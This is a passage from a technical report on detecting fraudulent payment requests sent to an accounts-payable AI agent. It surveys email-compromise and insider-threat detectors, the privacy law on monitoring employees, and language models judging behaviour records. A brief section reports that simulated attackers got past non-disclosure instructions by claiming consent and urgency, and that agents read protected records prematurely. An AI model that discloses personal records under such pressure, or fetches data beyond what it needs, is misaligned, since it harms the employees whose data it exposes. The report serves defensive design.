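Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, tried to reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence for each alert. Their system compares each user with a moving average of that user's own activity and with people in similar roles. It raises a confirmed alert only if the total score passes a threshold and at least two kinds of evidence support it, such as an odd login and a large export of files. In their own simulation of 42 people, eight of them malicious, a simpler version of the system produced 33.7 false alerts per run and the full version produced 0.2. However, the average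 time to detection rose from about 20 simulation steps to 53. That delay may be acceptable when someone is stealing files over several weeks, but a payment can be sent in minutes.

The system did much worse on CERT release 4.2, with 6.32 false positives a day among 252 users. At that rate, the invented company with 2,000 employees would get about 50 a day. Even so, 6.32 was a large improvement on the 79.72 a day from a version with simple rules and thresholds. CERT is also a simulation, so Kausar and colleagues are wrong to call it "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and to present the result as evidence that their approach works outside a simulation.

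Kausar and colleagues also report how many malicious users the system identified at least once, which gives a higher F1 of 0.675. The recall of 0.814 matches 57 of 70 users, so all 70 of the release's malicious users appear to have been among the 252. If so, more than a quarter of the workforce was malicious, and flagging everybody would have given an F1 of 0.43. The precision of 0.576 would then mean that the system flagged 99 people, including 42 of the 182 innocent employees (23%).

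## Building a baseline of who asks whom for what

The surprise score in the previous section used only a request's kind and hour. A request also has a sender, a recipient and an object, such as a particular supplier's bank record, and a baseline can learn which of these usually go together. It might show that the finance manager often changes bank details but has never dealt with this supplier.

The best evidence on judging single messages comes from email, because a few research teams tested detectors on real company mail between 2014 and 2019. The detectors' false alarm rates ranged from one in 12 messages to one in five million, mostly because some teams defined the attack more narrowly than others.

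### The features of a request

The simplest feature is whether the sender's name and address have appeared together before. Checking this exposes lookalike addresses, but it also flags many honest senders. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) studied almost four years of email at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research lab. Of the names that appeared on at least 100 emails, 52% had used more than one address. People write from personal accounts, and different people can share a name. Flagging every new address under a known name would have produced more than 1.3 million alerts.

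An email can also carry a separate reply-to address. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) includes a message that appears to come from an employee's real address but directs replies to an Outlook account. A different reply-to address can be innocent too, since services such as LinkedIn and Salesforce use one when they send email on employees' behalf.

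Other features describe the sender's writing habits, the time of the message and the kind of request. An agent can identify the kind of request more directly than an email filter can, because it has access to the record it is about to change. The filter has to infer from words such as "urgent" that somebody wants money moved.

The remaining features come from a communication graph, a map of who writes to whom, with a point for each address and a line between any two that have corresponded. Khadka, Koirala and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-then-Verify*, give formulas for turning the map into a score. They start with past contact:

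h = (days on which the sender emailed the recipient) / (days on which the sender did not)

f = h / (K + h)

K is a typical value across all pairs of people, so f runs from 0 for strangers towards 1 for constant correspondents. If the sender wrote on 50 of the past 250 days, h is 50/200 = 0.25, and if K is also 0.25, f is 0.5. A second number, s, measures how similar the two people's positions in the graph are. The score combines them:

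suspicion = α(1 − f) + β(1 − s) + γ · f · (1 − s)

The designer chooses the weights α, β and γ. The first term grows when two people have had little contact, and the second when they work in different parts of the organization. The third grows when they write to each other often even though their positions give them no obvious reason to.

These formulas need changing for an agent that everybody writes to, because a line from the manager to the accounts-payable agent reveals almost nothing. A line from the manager to the supplier would be more useful, with f measuring how often the manager has made requests about that supplier. Graph features are also weak on their own. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier detector that used graph features to find compromised accounts and had false-positive rates of 20% to 40%.

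### Learning how each person writes email

*That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) presents IdentityMailer, a system that tries to detect whether an account's owner wrote each email. It learns how the owner writes, how they compose and time messages, and whom they contact. For each employee, it trains a classifier to distinguish that person's emails from a mixture of other people's, so habits that everyone shares have little effect on the result. This also makes imitation harder, because a thief with access to only the owner's mailbox can see the owner's habits but not which ones are distinctive.

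For genuine mail, they used 126,075 emails from 148 people at Enron, an energy company whose correspondence became public during legal investigations. For attacks, they took real malicious emails that a security company had collected and changed the sender to each Enron user in turn. The malicious emails included 546 spearphishing emails, which target a particular person or company to steal passwords or other sensitive information.

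Once a user had sent 1,000 emails, IdentityMailer caught about 90% of the attacks but also flagged about 8% of genuine emails. After 8,000 emails, it flagged about 1.7% of genuine emails. Writing style alone did much worse, flagging 22% of genuine emails after 1,000 emails. Style analysis needs about 250 words to be reliable, and 78% of the Enron emails were shorter than that.

Stringhini and Thonnard considered these rates acceptable because a flag only makes the sender enter a code from their phone. But they cite an average of 33 emails a day for a corporate user. At a rate of one in 12, that user would face nearly three checks a day. At the invented company, 5,000 requests a day would produce about 417 checks at the higher rate and 86 at the lower one.

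The attacks were also fairly easy to spot, because the people who wrote them weren't imitating anyone at Enron. Stringhini and Thonnard then altered the spearphishing emails to copy each user's busiest hour, most frequent contact and 20 most common words. The system still caught about 82% of them for a user with 1,000 sent emails.

### Ranking messages that look suspicious in every way

At the Berkeley lab, Ho and colleagues looked for something much more specific, a targeted email that leads an employee to a fake login page. They had too few known attacks to train a classifier, so they ranked events by how suspicious they were in every feature at once. They called the method Directed Anomaly Scoring. It works like this when the sender may be a compromised account:

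1. *Compute four numbers* whenever an employee clicks a link in an email. Two describe the website: how many times employees had visited it before, and how many days before the email arrived the first visit took place. The other two describe the city from which the sender logged in: how many employees have logged in from there, and how many times this sender has.
2. *Fix the direction of suspicion.* For all four numbers, lower is worse.
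3. *Score each click* by counting the other clicks that it matches or beats for suspicion on all four numbers.
4. *Rank the past month's clicks* every night and keep the top ones. With a budget of two alerts a day, the system keeps 60.
5. *Raise an alert* when a new click is at least as suspicious, on all four numbers, as any one of those 60.

Here are four invented clicks, scored against one another:

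| Click | Past visits to the site | Days since first visit | Employees who have logged in from the city | Sender's past logins from the city | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief in a stolen account links to a fake login page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A travelling employee links to a well-known site | 5,000 | 600 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A remote worker links to a new site | 2 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 0 |
| An employee living near the lab links to a popular site | 8,000 | 700 | 900 | 40 | 0 |

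The remote worker has an unfamiliar link and an unusual location, but 300 past logins explain the location, so the score is zero. Standard anomaly detectors look for values that are unusually high or unusually low. The best of the three that Ho and colleagues tested raised needless alerts about remote workers like this one, and about employees whose numbers were unusually high and therefore harmless.

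The full system had separate versions for spoofed names, unknown senders and compromised accounts, and a combined budget of ten alerts a day. It detected 17 of 19 attacks, including two successful password thefts that the lab hadn't known about. With the same budget, the best standard detector found four and would have needed 91 alerts a day to find 17.

About one in 500 alerts was an attack, according to Cidon and colleagues. The lab could tolerate so many false alarms because an analyst could dismiss most of them in two seconds by reading the subject, sender and link, and could review a month's alerts in under 15 minutes. Some of the 19 attacks were identified from alerts raised by earlier versions of the same detector, so the true recall may be lower than 17 in 19.

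An attacker can evade detection by making a single feature look normal. One of the two missed attacks put its fake login page on Dropbox, a site employees visited regularly. A thief who connected from the finance manager's home town, as the Instagram attacker appears to have done, would also score much lower.

The method could suit the accounts-payable agent if the company chose features for which only one extreme is suspicious. These might include how many requests the manager has made about this supplier, how many the manager's peer group has made, and how long the supplier's contact address has been on file. Only a low number would be suspicious in each case, so a manager with an unusually long history with the supplier wouldn't set off an alert.

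### Outsiders posing as colleagues

Cidon and colleagues built BEC-Guard, part of a commercial product from the email-security company Barracuda Networks. BEC-Guard looks for outsiders who pose as employees. Its first stage reads only the email's header and compares the name, address and reply-to address with the organization's past mail. Messages that look like impersonation go on to a second stage, which examines the text and any links for signs of fraud.

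They tested it on 200 million emails from several hundred organizations, in which they had identified 4,221 attacks. They used half of the emails for training and half for testing. The first stage caught every attack they had labelled, but only 11.7% of its flags were correct. Most of the false alarms came from employees using personal or university addresses. Adding the second stage raised precision to 98.2% and cut false positives from one in 6,300 emails to one in 5.3 million, while recall fell only to 96.9%.

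The first stage is a baseline, but the second is closer to a collection of signatures because it learned from the wording and links of past attacks. The phrases most typical of the fraudulent emails were about urgency. The second stage missed one request for gift card information because no attack in its training data had asked for that.

The recall figure is probably too high, because Cidon and colleagues found the attacks by searching for emails that fitted their assumptions, for example that the impostor uses an employee's name with a different address. They also looked at five organizations that had reported missed attacks. BEC-Guard had caught 60 attacks there in one month, and the customers reported another five. Two of those five impersonated someone outside the organization, such as a vendor, which is a serious gap for an agent that pays suppliers. BEC-Guard also ignores compromised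 accounts by design.

### Phishing from real accounts

In lateral phishing, an attacker uses a compromised account inside an organization to send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other valuable information. Ho and colleagues studied it in 2019 using 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organizations. In the test period, which covered 87 million of these emails, their detector found 96 of 110 known incidents (87.3%), including 49 that no user had reported. It also raised 316 false alarms, about one in 277,000 emails, for a precision of 23.3%.

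This is a good result against senders with the right name and address, but the baseline contributed little to it. The trained model gave a weight of 0.42 to how obscure the link's website was worldwide and 0.34 to the number of recipients, neither of which requires knowledge of the organization. Two features compared a message with the organization's own recent mail. Whether the group of recipients resembled an earlier one had a weight of 0.17, and whether employees usually linked to that website had a weight of 0.01. The remaining 0.06 went to a list of suspicious words.

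The detector mostly caught people who sent obscure links to many recipients. More than 94% of the known attackers emailed over 100 people, though this share is probably inflated because the detector looked for that behaviour. A request to the accounts-payable agent has one recipient and may contain no link. Users reported 40 emails from 12 compromised accounts that contained fake wire transfers or malicious attachments, but the detector only looked for malicious links.

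The time of day was a poor clue. In 147 of the 180 incidents, the attackers were active at much the same hours as the account owners. Another 18 incidents fell outside the owner's usual hours, and 15 came from accounts that had sent nothing for a month. An odd hour added 6 bits to the experienced clerk's score in the previous section, but the hour would not have helped a baseline detect most of these attackers.

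Asking the sender for confirmation didn't always help either. When recipients replied to ask whether a message was genuine, 27 attackers wrote back to reassure them. An agent that checks a request by replying to it may likewise get its answer from the attacker.

### Why narrow detectors raise fewer false alarms

| Study | What the detector looks for | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringhini and Thonnard | Any email the account's owner didn't write | About 90% | 1 in 12 |
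| Ho and colleagues, 2017 | Clicked links to fake login pages | 17 of 19 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2019 | Malicious links from compromised accounts | 87.3% | 1 in 277,000 |
| Cidon and colleagues | Outsiders posing as employees | 96.9% | 1 in 5.3 million |

IdentityMailer flags any email that doesn't seem like the owner's work, but people write differently for many reasons. The other detectors could ignore most unusual mail because it didn't resemble the one attack they were looking for. General insider-threat systems have the same problem as IdentityMailer, which may be why PRODIGAL's general detector did worse in its top 500 cases than the one built for a particular plot. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026), which deals with intruders who move between computers on a network, notes that rare but legitimate behaviour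 still causes many false positives in anomaly-based detection.

Narrow detectors also look better when their alerts are counted as a share of all email rather than of the emails they examined. The Berkeley detector examined only emails in which somebody had clicked a link, about 2 million out of 372 million. Ten alerts a day is 0.004% of all the lab's email, but about 0.7% of the emails with a clicked link. Nearly every message an agent receives asks it to do something, so it can't set most of its messages aside as irrelevant. At 0.7%, the invented company would have 35 false alarms a day.

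Narrow detectors also use features based on how the attack works. A password thief needs a believable sender and a website to collect the password, so Ho and colleagues required both to look suspicious. Someone stealing a supplier's payments needs a believable request and a bank account they control. A detector for that theft could therefore use both the manager's history with the supplier and whether the new account has been verified.

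The last advantage is the amount of training data. Cidon and colleagues trained BEC-Guard on more than 7,000 labelled attacks from 1,500 organizations. The invented company, which receives five impersonations every 20 working days, would need over a century to collect that many. It would have to use a detector trained on many companies' mail or rank its own requests as the Berkeley lab did.

### Email attacks in the age of language models

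The mail in these studies dates from before attackers had capable language models. In the 2019 study, only 7% of lateral phishing incidents had content tailored to the recipient or organization. Ho and colleagues suggested that tailoring might not have been worth the extra effort, but it takes much less effort now. According to *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025), attackers can use language models to produce many messages that say the same thing in different words, which defeats exact text matching. *PhishSigma++* (2026) argues that repeated templates and mass mailing are weak signals when an attacker writes to a single employee, and relies instead on contradictions between parts of a message, such as a sender and a link that don't belong together.

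Some newer detectors were tested on easier tasks than older ones. In *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, Dube (2025) trained a neural network to recognize a sender's style and reported high accuracy. But the genuine emails came from only two Enron employees, 369 from each, and many of the fakes were emails that GPT-4 had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, whereas an attacker would ask for the employee's style. Khadka and colleagues also used Enron emails and added five invented attack campaigns. Neither experiment shows how well an email baseline would work against attackers at a company today.

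### What an agent loses outside email

Many agents take requests by chat, ticket or phone, where some of these features disappear.

| Feature | Chat | Ticket | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual address | Account ID | Account ID | Phone number, which a caller can fake |
| Reply-to address | None | Usually none | None, though a caller may offer a number |
| Other recipients | Often none | Usually none | None |
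| Writing habits | Very short messages | Little free text | No spelling or punctuation |
| Kind of request | Agent must infer it | Often a menu choice | Agent must infer it |

Tickets are probably easier to model than chat or voice requests, because they often name the action and the record in separate fields. With chat and voice, the agent has to interpret more of the request, and a mistake would put the wrong event into the baseline.

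The agent will also have less history for each person. Even if employees sent all 5,000 of the invented company's daily requests, they would average 2.5 each. IdentityMailer needed 1,000 emails from a user to reach one false alarm in 12. At that rate, an average employee would take 400 working days to send the agent that many requests. The company could add employees' ordinary email to the baseline, but it would then have to analyse far more of what they write.

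## Limiting what the baseline collects about employees

Adding employees' ordinary email to the baseline would give the agent a longer history of each person, but it would also include messages unrelated to paying suppliers, such as those to a doctor or a union. Under European law, a company must justify each kind of data it collects about its staff, and some of this data would do little to help detect theft.

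### What the records reveal

| Source | What it adds to the baseline | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Message text | Writing habits and usual requests | Illness, mood, complaints about managers, plans to leave |
| Typing rhythm | Whether the usual person is typing | Injury, tiredness |
| Login and message times | Usual working hours | Sick leave, caring duties, religious observance |
| Sign-in locations | Usual places and networks | Hospital stays, a move to a new partner's home |
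| Communication graph | Who deals with whom | Contact with a union, a lawyer or the company doctor |
| HR records | Reasons for absences and changes of role | Pregnancy, disability, disciplinary trouble |

Leaving out message text solves only part of the problem. A communication graph built only from addresses and dates would still show that an employee had started writing to a union organizer twice a week. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to data that reveal someone's health or union membership. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly.

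Some sensitive facts help the agent detect anomalous requests. If the finance manager is on sick leave, a request from the manager's account deserves suspicion. But the agent only needs to know that the manager is away, which the HR system can report as a yes or no without giving the reason.

### How monitoring harms employees

*AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples of workers, Ravid and colleagues found that electronic performance monitoring increased stress, and they found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers viewed monitoring more favorably when it was open and less invasive. A security baseline has a different purpose, but employees may experience it the same way if it reads the same messages.

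The chilling effect on communication is harder to measure because unsent messages leave no record. The nearest evidence comes from outside the workplace, where Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics less often after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Employees who fear what the baseline collects could also move their conversations to personal phones, which would make its data less complete and less representative of how the company works.

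Monitoring can also cast suspicion on people who have done nothing wrong. In *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis*, Gelman and Hastings (2025) had two language models score job reviews for signs of insider threat, from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). In one invented review, the writer complained of manipulated data, pressure to misrepresent findings, and burnout. An honest employee reporting misconduct might write the same review, but the models gave it 0.15 and 0.10, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote that the burnout could push employees "toward desperate measures".

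The human expert in the study wasn't obviously fairer than the models. In a real review, a well-paid developer who wanted a more challenging job wrote that no amount of money was "enough". The expert scored this at 0.12, a critical threat, while the models gave it 0.75 and 0.85. The expert also treated objecting to managers' misconduct and wanting to work elsewhere as signs of high risk. If the company put scores like these into its baseline, an employee who complained about a manager could find it harder to get an invoice paid.

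### Who gets the false alarms

Researchers who test these detectors rarely report false alarms separately for part-time, disabled, travelling or newly hired staff, so the evidence that some groups get more false alarms is indirect. The clearest sign is that IdentityMailer's false alarms became much rarer as a user's history grew from 1,000 to 8,000 sent emails. A full-time employee who sends 33 emails a day would take about a year to send 8,000, while someone who works half the hours and sends half as many emails would take about two years.

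Travelling and remote staff have a similar problem with location. At the Berkeley lab, remote workers triggered needless alerts. The effect on new staff depends on the design. IdentityMailer would flag them more often, but the surprise score, which relies on peers at first, was lowest for the new clerk.

There is even less evidence about disabled employees. Legislators warned in recital 57 of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, that AI used to manage workers may perpetuate discrimination, including against disabled people, but they offered no measurement. Such discrimination could arise because an employee who dictates messages, or who works in short spells due to fatigue, may differ from colleagues every day.

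An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some employees. Suppose 100 of the invented company's 2,000 employees have irregular patterns and send 250 of the 5,000 daily requests. If the agent wrongly flags 8% of their requests and 0.63% of everyone else's, it raises about 50 false alarms a day, an overall rate of 1%, but 40% of those alarms fall on 5% of the staff. The company can compare false-alarm rates by contract type, length of service and travel, which it already records. Comparing them by disability is more awkward, since the company would first have to collect or use health data.

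### Necessity and notice in European law

A company in the EU needs a legal basis under the GDPR for handling personal data. Employees' consent seldom works as one because they can't easily refuse. Most employers would rely instead on "legitimate interests", which requires that they have a lawful purpose, that the processing is necessary for it, and that employees' rights don't outweigh it. Preventing payment fraud is a lawful purpose. Necessity is harder to show because the company could phone the supplier to check every change of bank details, so it would have to show that a baseline built from everyone's mail does something those calls don't.

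The company must also collect no more data than the purpose requires, a principle called data minimization. If the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before it starts. The assessment describes the processing, evaluates whether it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks and the measures to address them.

The leading human-rights case on reading employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. Bogdan Bărbulescu had set up a Yahoo Messenger account to deal with his employer's clients. According to the American Society of International Law, the company monitored the account, found personal conversations with his brother and fiancée, and fired him in 2007. In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that his right to private life and correspondence had been violated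 (press release, *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017).

The judges didn't forbid monitoring, but they said an employer's rules "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They faulted Romania's courts for failing to strike a fair balance, in particular because the courts never determined whether Bărbulescu had received notice that his employer might monitor his messages, as the Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* explains. They told national courts to consider how intrusive the monitoring was, why the employer did it, whether a milder method would have worked, and how it affected the employee. Reading the content of messages needs a stronger justification than recording their flow.

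### Two French fines and an appeal

The French data-protection authority, CNIL, fined a real-estate company €40,000 in December 2024 for excessive surveillance. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) reports that the company's software recorded employees as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity. The company had not carried out an impact assessment. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the software also took regular screenshots and timed visits to websites, which CNIL considered contrary to data minimization.

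Amazon's French warehouse business was fined €32 million in 2023, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million and accepted three measurements taken from workers' handheld scanners. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons. The first indicator registered two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart, to catch errors in storing items. The second registered only gaps of more than ten minutes, and the third covered only the time just before and after breaks.

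But the court upheld the finding against Amazon for keeping all of its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days, and set the fine at €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the objection was that Amazon kept the indicators without distinguishing between them and used them for several purposes. Amazon lost because it couldn't show why it needed each indicator for that long, and the ruling didn't make 31 days a general limit. The invented company should expect to have to justify how long it keeps each feature in its baseline.

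A French case should discourage companies from keeping the baseline secret to stop thieves from studying it. *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025), by the employment-law firm Flichy Grangé, describes a company that used hidden cameras to detect workplace theft and couldn't show that the system was temporary and proportionate. French employers normally have to inform employees and consult their representatives on the works council before monitoring anyone. A company can tell employees what kinds of data the baseline uses without publishing the alert threshold.

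### Works councils in Germany and practice in the United States

German works councils have more power than French ones over monitoring. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives them a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer needs their agreement to introduce such a device, and a conciliation committee decides if the two sides can't agree. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to" as covering any device capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An agent that keeps a history of each employee's requests would almost certainly qualify.

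Federal law in the United States restricts employers much less. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 limits the interception of messages, but its exceptions for consent and ordinary business use give companies wide freedom to monitor their own systems. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, and California's consumer privacy law has fully covered employees' data since 2023. Spying on union activity can violate the National Labor Relations Act, so the line in the graph between an employee and a union organizer is a legal risk in the United States as well as in Europe.

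### When the baseline counts as high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including those intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of workers. Whether this covers a fraud baseline depends on how the company uses it. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat either monitoring or evaluating as enough. The draft's examples of behaviour include patterns of interaction with colleagues, engagement with trade unions, and "potential adherence to workplace rules (e.g., employee risk profiling)".

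The same draft excludes systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets. A baseline used to check whether the finance manager really sent a message seems to fit this exclusion. Using one to estimate how likely the manager is to steal also protects company assets, but it looks more like employee risk profiling, and the Commission doesn't resolve the overlap. A company could use the same history for both. If it also used the scores in appraisals, protecting assets would no longer be the exclusive purpose.

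The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to the credit-scoring category, so it doesn't help an employer here. A general exemption covers systems in a high-risk category that perform only minor tasks, such as preparing material for a human assessor, but it doesn't apply to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) lists monitoring tools that rely on behavioural scoring among those affected. The Commission gives a closely related example of software that looks for deviations from past recruitment decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification.

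Who receives the flag also matters. The Commission would leave out a system that warns workers of possible mistakes, such as sending information to the wrong recipient, provided it warns nobody else in the organization. The accounts-payable agent might also be left out if it held the request, phoned the finance manager on a known number, and alerted the security team only if the manager denied sending it.

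The EU AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work that uses biometric data. The Commission counts the way someone types as biometric data, but not the text they type. So the ban would cover inferring anger from keystrokes, but not from the words of an email. The GDPR would still apply to both.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and delayed its high-risk duties. For employment systems, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Employers will then have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system and assign people to oversee it. They will also have to keep the system's own logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The company will need to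 separate those logs from the employee data it is trying to delete.

### Information that stays in its setting

Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity helps explain why a legal baseline can still seem like a betrayal. Under this theory, information remains subject to the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can violate privacy, even if the information was never secret.

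Suppose an employee emails HR in confidence to request time off for chemotherapy, and HR uses the email to arrange the leave. If the accounts-payable agent reads it to work out why the employee is approving invoices at 3 a.m., the same information about the same person goes to a different recipient on different terms. The employee's request to the agent doesn't raise this problem, because the employee wrote it for the agent to act on. By this standard, the agent can learn freely from the requests it receives but needs a separate justification to learn from anyone's other mail.

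An agent that reads mail can harm an employee even if no person sees the result. If it reads the chemotherapy email, it can delay the employee's invoices because of it, and it can also mention it to someone. The opposing argument, that software reading mail harms nobody until a person sees the result, is persuasive for a virus scanner, which reads every attachment and reports almost nothing. Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, made a similar argument about intelligence gathering in 2005, reasoning that a computer isn't sentient and that its initial sifting keeps most private data from human eyes.

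### An agent that repeats its baseline

If the baseline's records are in the text the model reads, the agent may repeat them to an impostor. For example, it could reveal the manager's health by explaining that it held a payment because the manager is in hospital. If it mentions that the manager normally writes between nine and five, the impostor learns when to try again.

Telling the model not to disclose employee records is a weak safeguard, since Zhang and Yang's simulated attackers often got past such instructions just by claiming consent and urgency. Agents may also fetch more than they need, as Zhao and Lin's did when they read protected records prematurely. A safer design has separate software compute the score and pass the model only a result such as "hold and confirm by phone". The model then can't repeat the records, but it also can't use them to explain an odd request or notice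 that the score is wrong.

### What each remedy costs in detection

Using only metadata, with no message content, would cause many more false alarms. BEC-Guard had about 840 times as many when it used only email headers as when it also read the text of the messages it had flagged. But it had to read the text of only about one message in 5,600, and the company could likewise open related mail only when the metadata looked suspicious. Writing style looks easier to give up, since it performed poorly on its own in IdentityMailer.

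**Role-level baselines and short retention.** The surprise formula shows what the agent loses when it has less history on each employee. The table gives the score for an employee's first request to change a supplier's bank details. It assumes the employee had been making 2.5 other requests a day, and it uses the earlier values for k and the peer rates.

| History the company keeps | Clerk | Engineer |
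|---|---|---|
| One year of personal history (625 requests) | 9.4 bits | 17.0 bits |
| 31 days of personal history (55 requests) | 6.7 bits | 14.4 bits |
| Role only | 5.6 bits | 13.3 bits |

A baseline that uses only roles loses 3.8 bits in each case. A thief using the engineer's account would still stand out, but one using the clerk's account would look much more ordinary. An honest clerk making a first change would also be less likely to face a check. PRODIGAL's top 500 cases for September showed that personal history isn't always the better guide, though comparing people with everyone else still required individual records for scoring. The main drawback of role-level baselines may be unfairness, because they cannot learn that an employee with a disability has always worked differently from colleagues.

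Deleting history after 31 days loses 2.7 bits, but it affects rare events more. A manager who pays an insurer once a year would appear to be paying a new recipient each time. The company could avoid this by keeping the date of the first payment and deleting the messages around it. The agent can likewise use the surprise formula with only running counts, without keeping old requests. These counts are still personal data, and the company would have to justify how long it keeps them.

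The company can replace each employee's name with a pseudonymous code and show reviewers the name only when a case looks serious. The scores don't change, because a code links a person's requests together as well as a name does. But hiding the sender would slow reviewers down. The Berkeley lab's analyst could dismiss most alerts at a glance partly because the sender was visible. Codes also protect people poorly in small teams, where everyone knows each other's habits, such as who works on Tuesday evenings. The data remain personal under the GDPR for the company, because it holds the key that matches codes to names.

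**Synthetic training data** uses no employee records, but this remedy gives up the most. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to create 385 log messages, four of which contained threats. Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o both found all four threats in each of three runs, but Sonnet flagged about 10% of the harmless messages and GPT-4o about 45%. Those rates would mean roughly 500 and 2,200 false alarms a day at the invented company.

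Even the perfect recall is weak evidence. Each log entry had a field for whether the application was approved, and the one threat that Gelman and colleagues print involved an unapproved application. The entries also didn't form sequences, so the models couldn't have caught a thief who took familiar steps in an unusual order. Gelman and Hastings's results on job reviews also suggest that synthetic text is easier to judge. The models' scores differed from the intended scores by an average of 0.09 on synthetic reviews, but from the expert's scores by 0.25 on real ones. The synthetic reviews were also more repetitive.

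Synthetic logs can help a company test its software before connecting it to anyone's records, but the agent needs real payment data to learn whether a particular finance manager has ever dealt with a particular supplier.

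## Having a language model judge behaviour records

A company could let a language model read the underlying records instead of giving the agent only a score or an instruction. When the finance manager writes from an airport, a model that also reads the travel booking can recognize that one trip explains several oddities, which a statistical score might count separately.

A statistical detector uses only the features its designers chose, so it can take travel bookings into account only if someone thought to include them. A language model can read a booking, a chat message and a sign-in log together, connect events that involve different people on different days, and give reasons for its verdict.

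### Ten models at a simulated company

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of records from an imaginary company. Ordinary software decided what happened each day and language models wrote only the messages, so the records couldn't contradict one another. Of the 2,904 records, 106 are traces of misconduct by three employees. Jordan carelessly leaves a password in some code. Tasha, a disgruntled employee, reads other departments' tickets and signs in at odd hours. Jax steals files and breaks into a colleague's account.

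Each model worked through three stages:

1. *Baseline calibration.* The model reads records from before the misconduct and flags anyone who seems anomalous. Every flag at this stage is a false alarm.
2. *Triage.* It reads the later records a week at a time and escalates anyone who shows at least two warning signs. A separate scan looks for single serious events, such as an exposed password.
3. *Verdict.* It reads each escalated employee's full history and chat messages, then returns "innocent", "suspicious" or "likely threat" with its evidence.

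The main scores leave out Jordan, whose single mistake never produces two warning signs. They therefore depend on whether a model identified Tasha and Jax and cleared everyone else. All ten models identified both. Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also cleared everyone else and scored an F1 of 1.0. The other eight scored 0.80 because they accused one innocent employee, Chris.

Models with the same verdict score raised very different numbers of false alarms. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80, but during calibration DeepSeek flagged one of 48 innocent employees and Llama flagged 39. Llama's verdict stage cleared nearly all of those 39, but only after it had fully investigated 41 people to find two guilty ones. At the same rate, Llama would flag more than 1,600 innocent people at the invented company with 2,000 employees.

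### Blaming the account's owner

Jax got into Chris's account through vishing, which is phishing by phone. Seventeen minutes after Jax called Chris, somebody signed in to the account. All ten models connected the call with the sign-in, but eight of them then treated the sign-in as evidence against Chris. The records from that day contained good evidence that somebody else had signed in:

| | The suspicious session | Chris's usual sessions |
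|---|---|---|
| Device | Mac | iPhone or Android phone |
| Second sign-in step | One-time code | Push notification or text message |
| Network | Home internet connection | Company network |
| Activity | No work followed the sign-in | Normal use of Zoom and Jira the same day |

Opus compared the suspicious session with Chris's usual devices and sign-in methods, noted that Chris was working normally at the time, and concluded that someone else was using the account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also cited evidence that cleared Chris, whose other sign-ins that day all came from a known device on the company network, but it still wrongly called Chris suspicious.

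Flynt argues that one person couldn't plausibly keep up two sessions on such different devices. That is too strong, since plenty of people use a work phone and a home laptop on the same day. The call from Jax makes theft much more likely than the devices do alone.

The answer options may have contributed to the mistake. The models could choose "innocent", "suspicious" or "likely threat", but had no option for an innocent person with a compromised account. DeepSeek labelled Chris a victim of social engineering and still returned "suspicious". Asking about the session and the person separately might have prevented this error, though it might not have corrected the answers from Mistral Large and GLM-5, which called Chris a likely threat.

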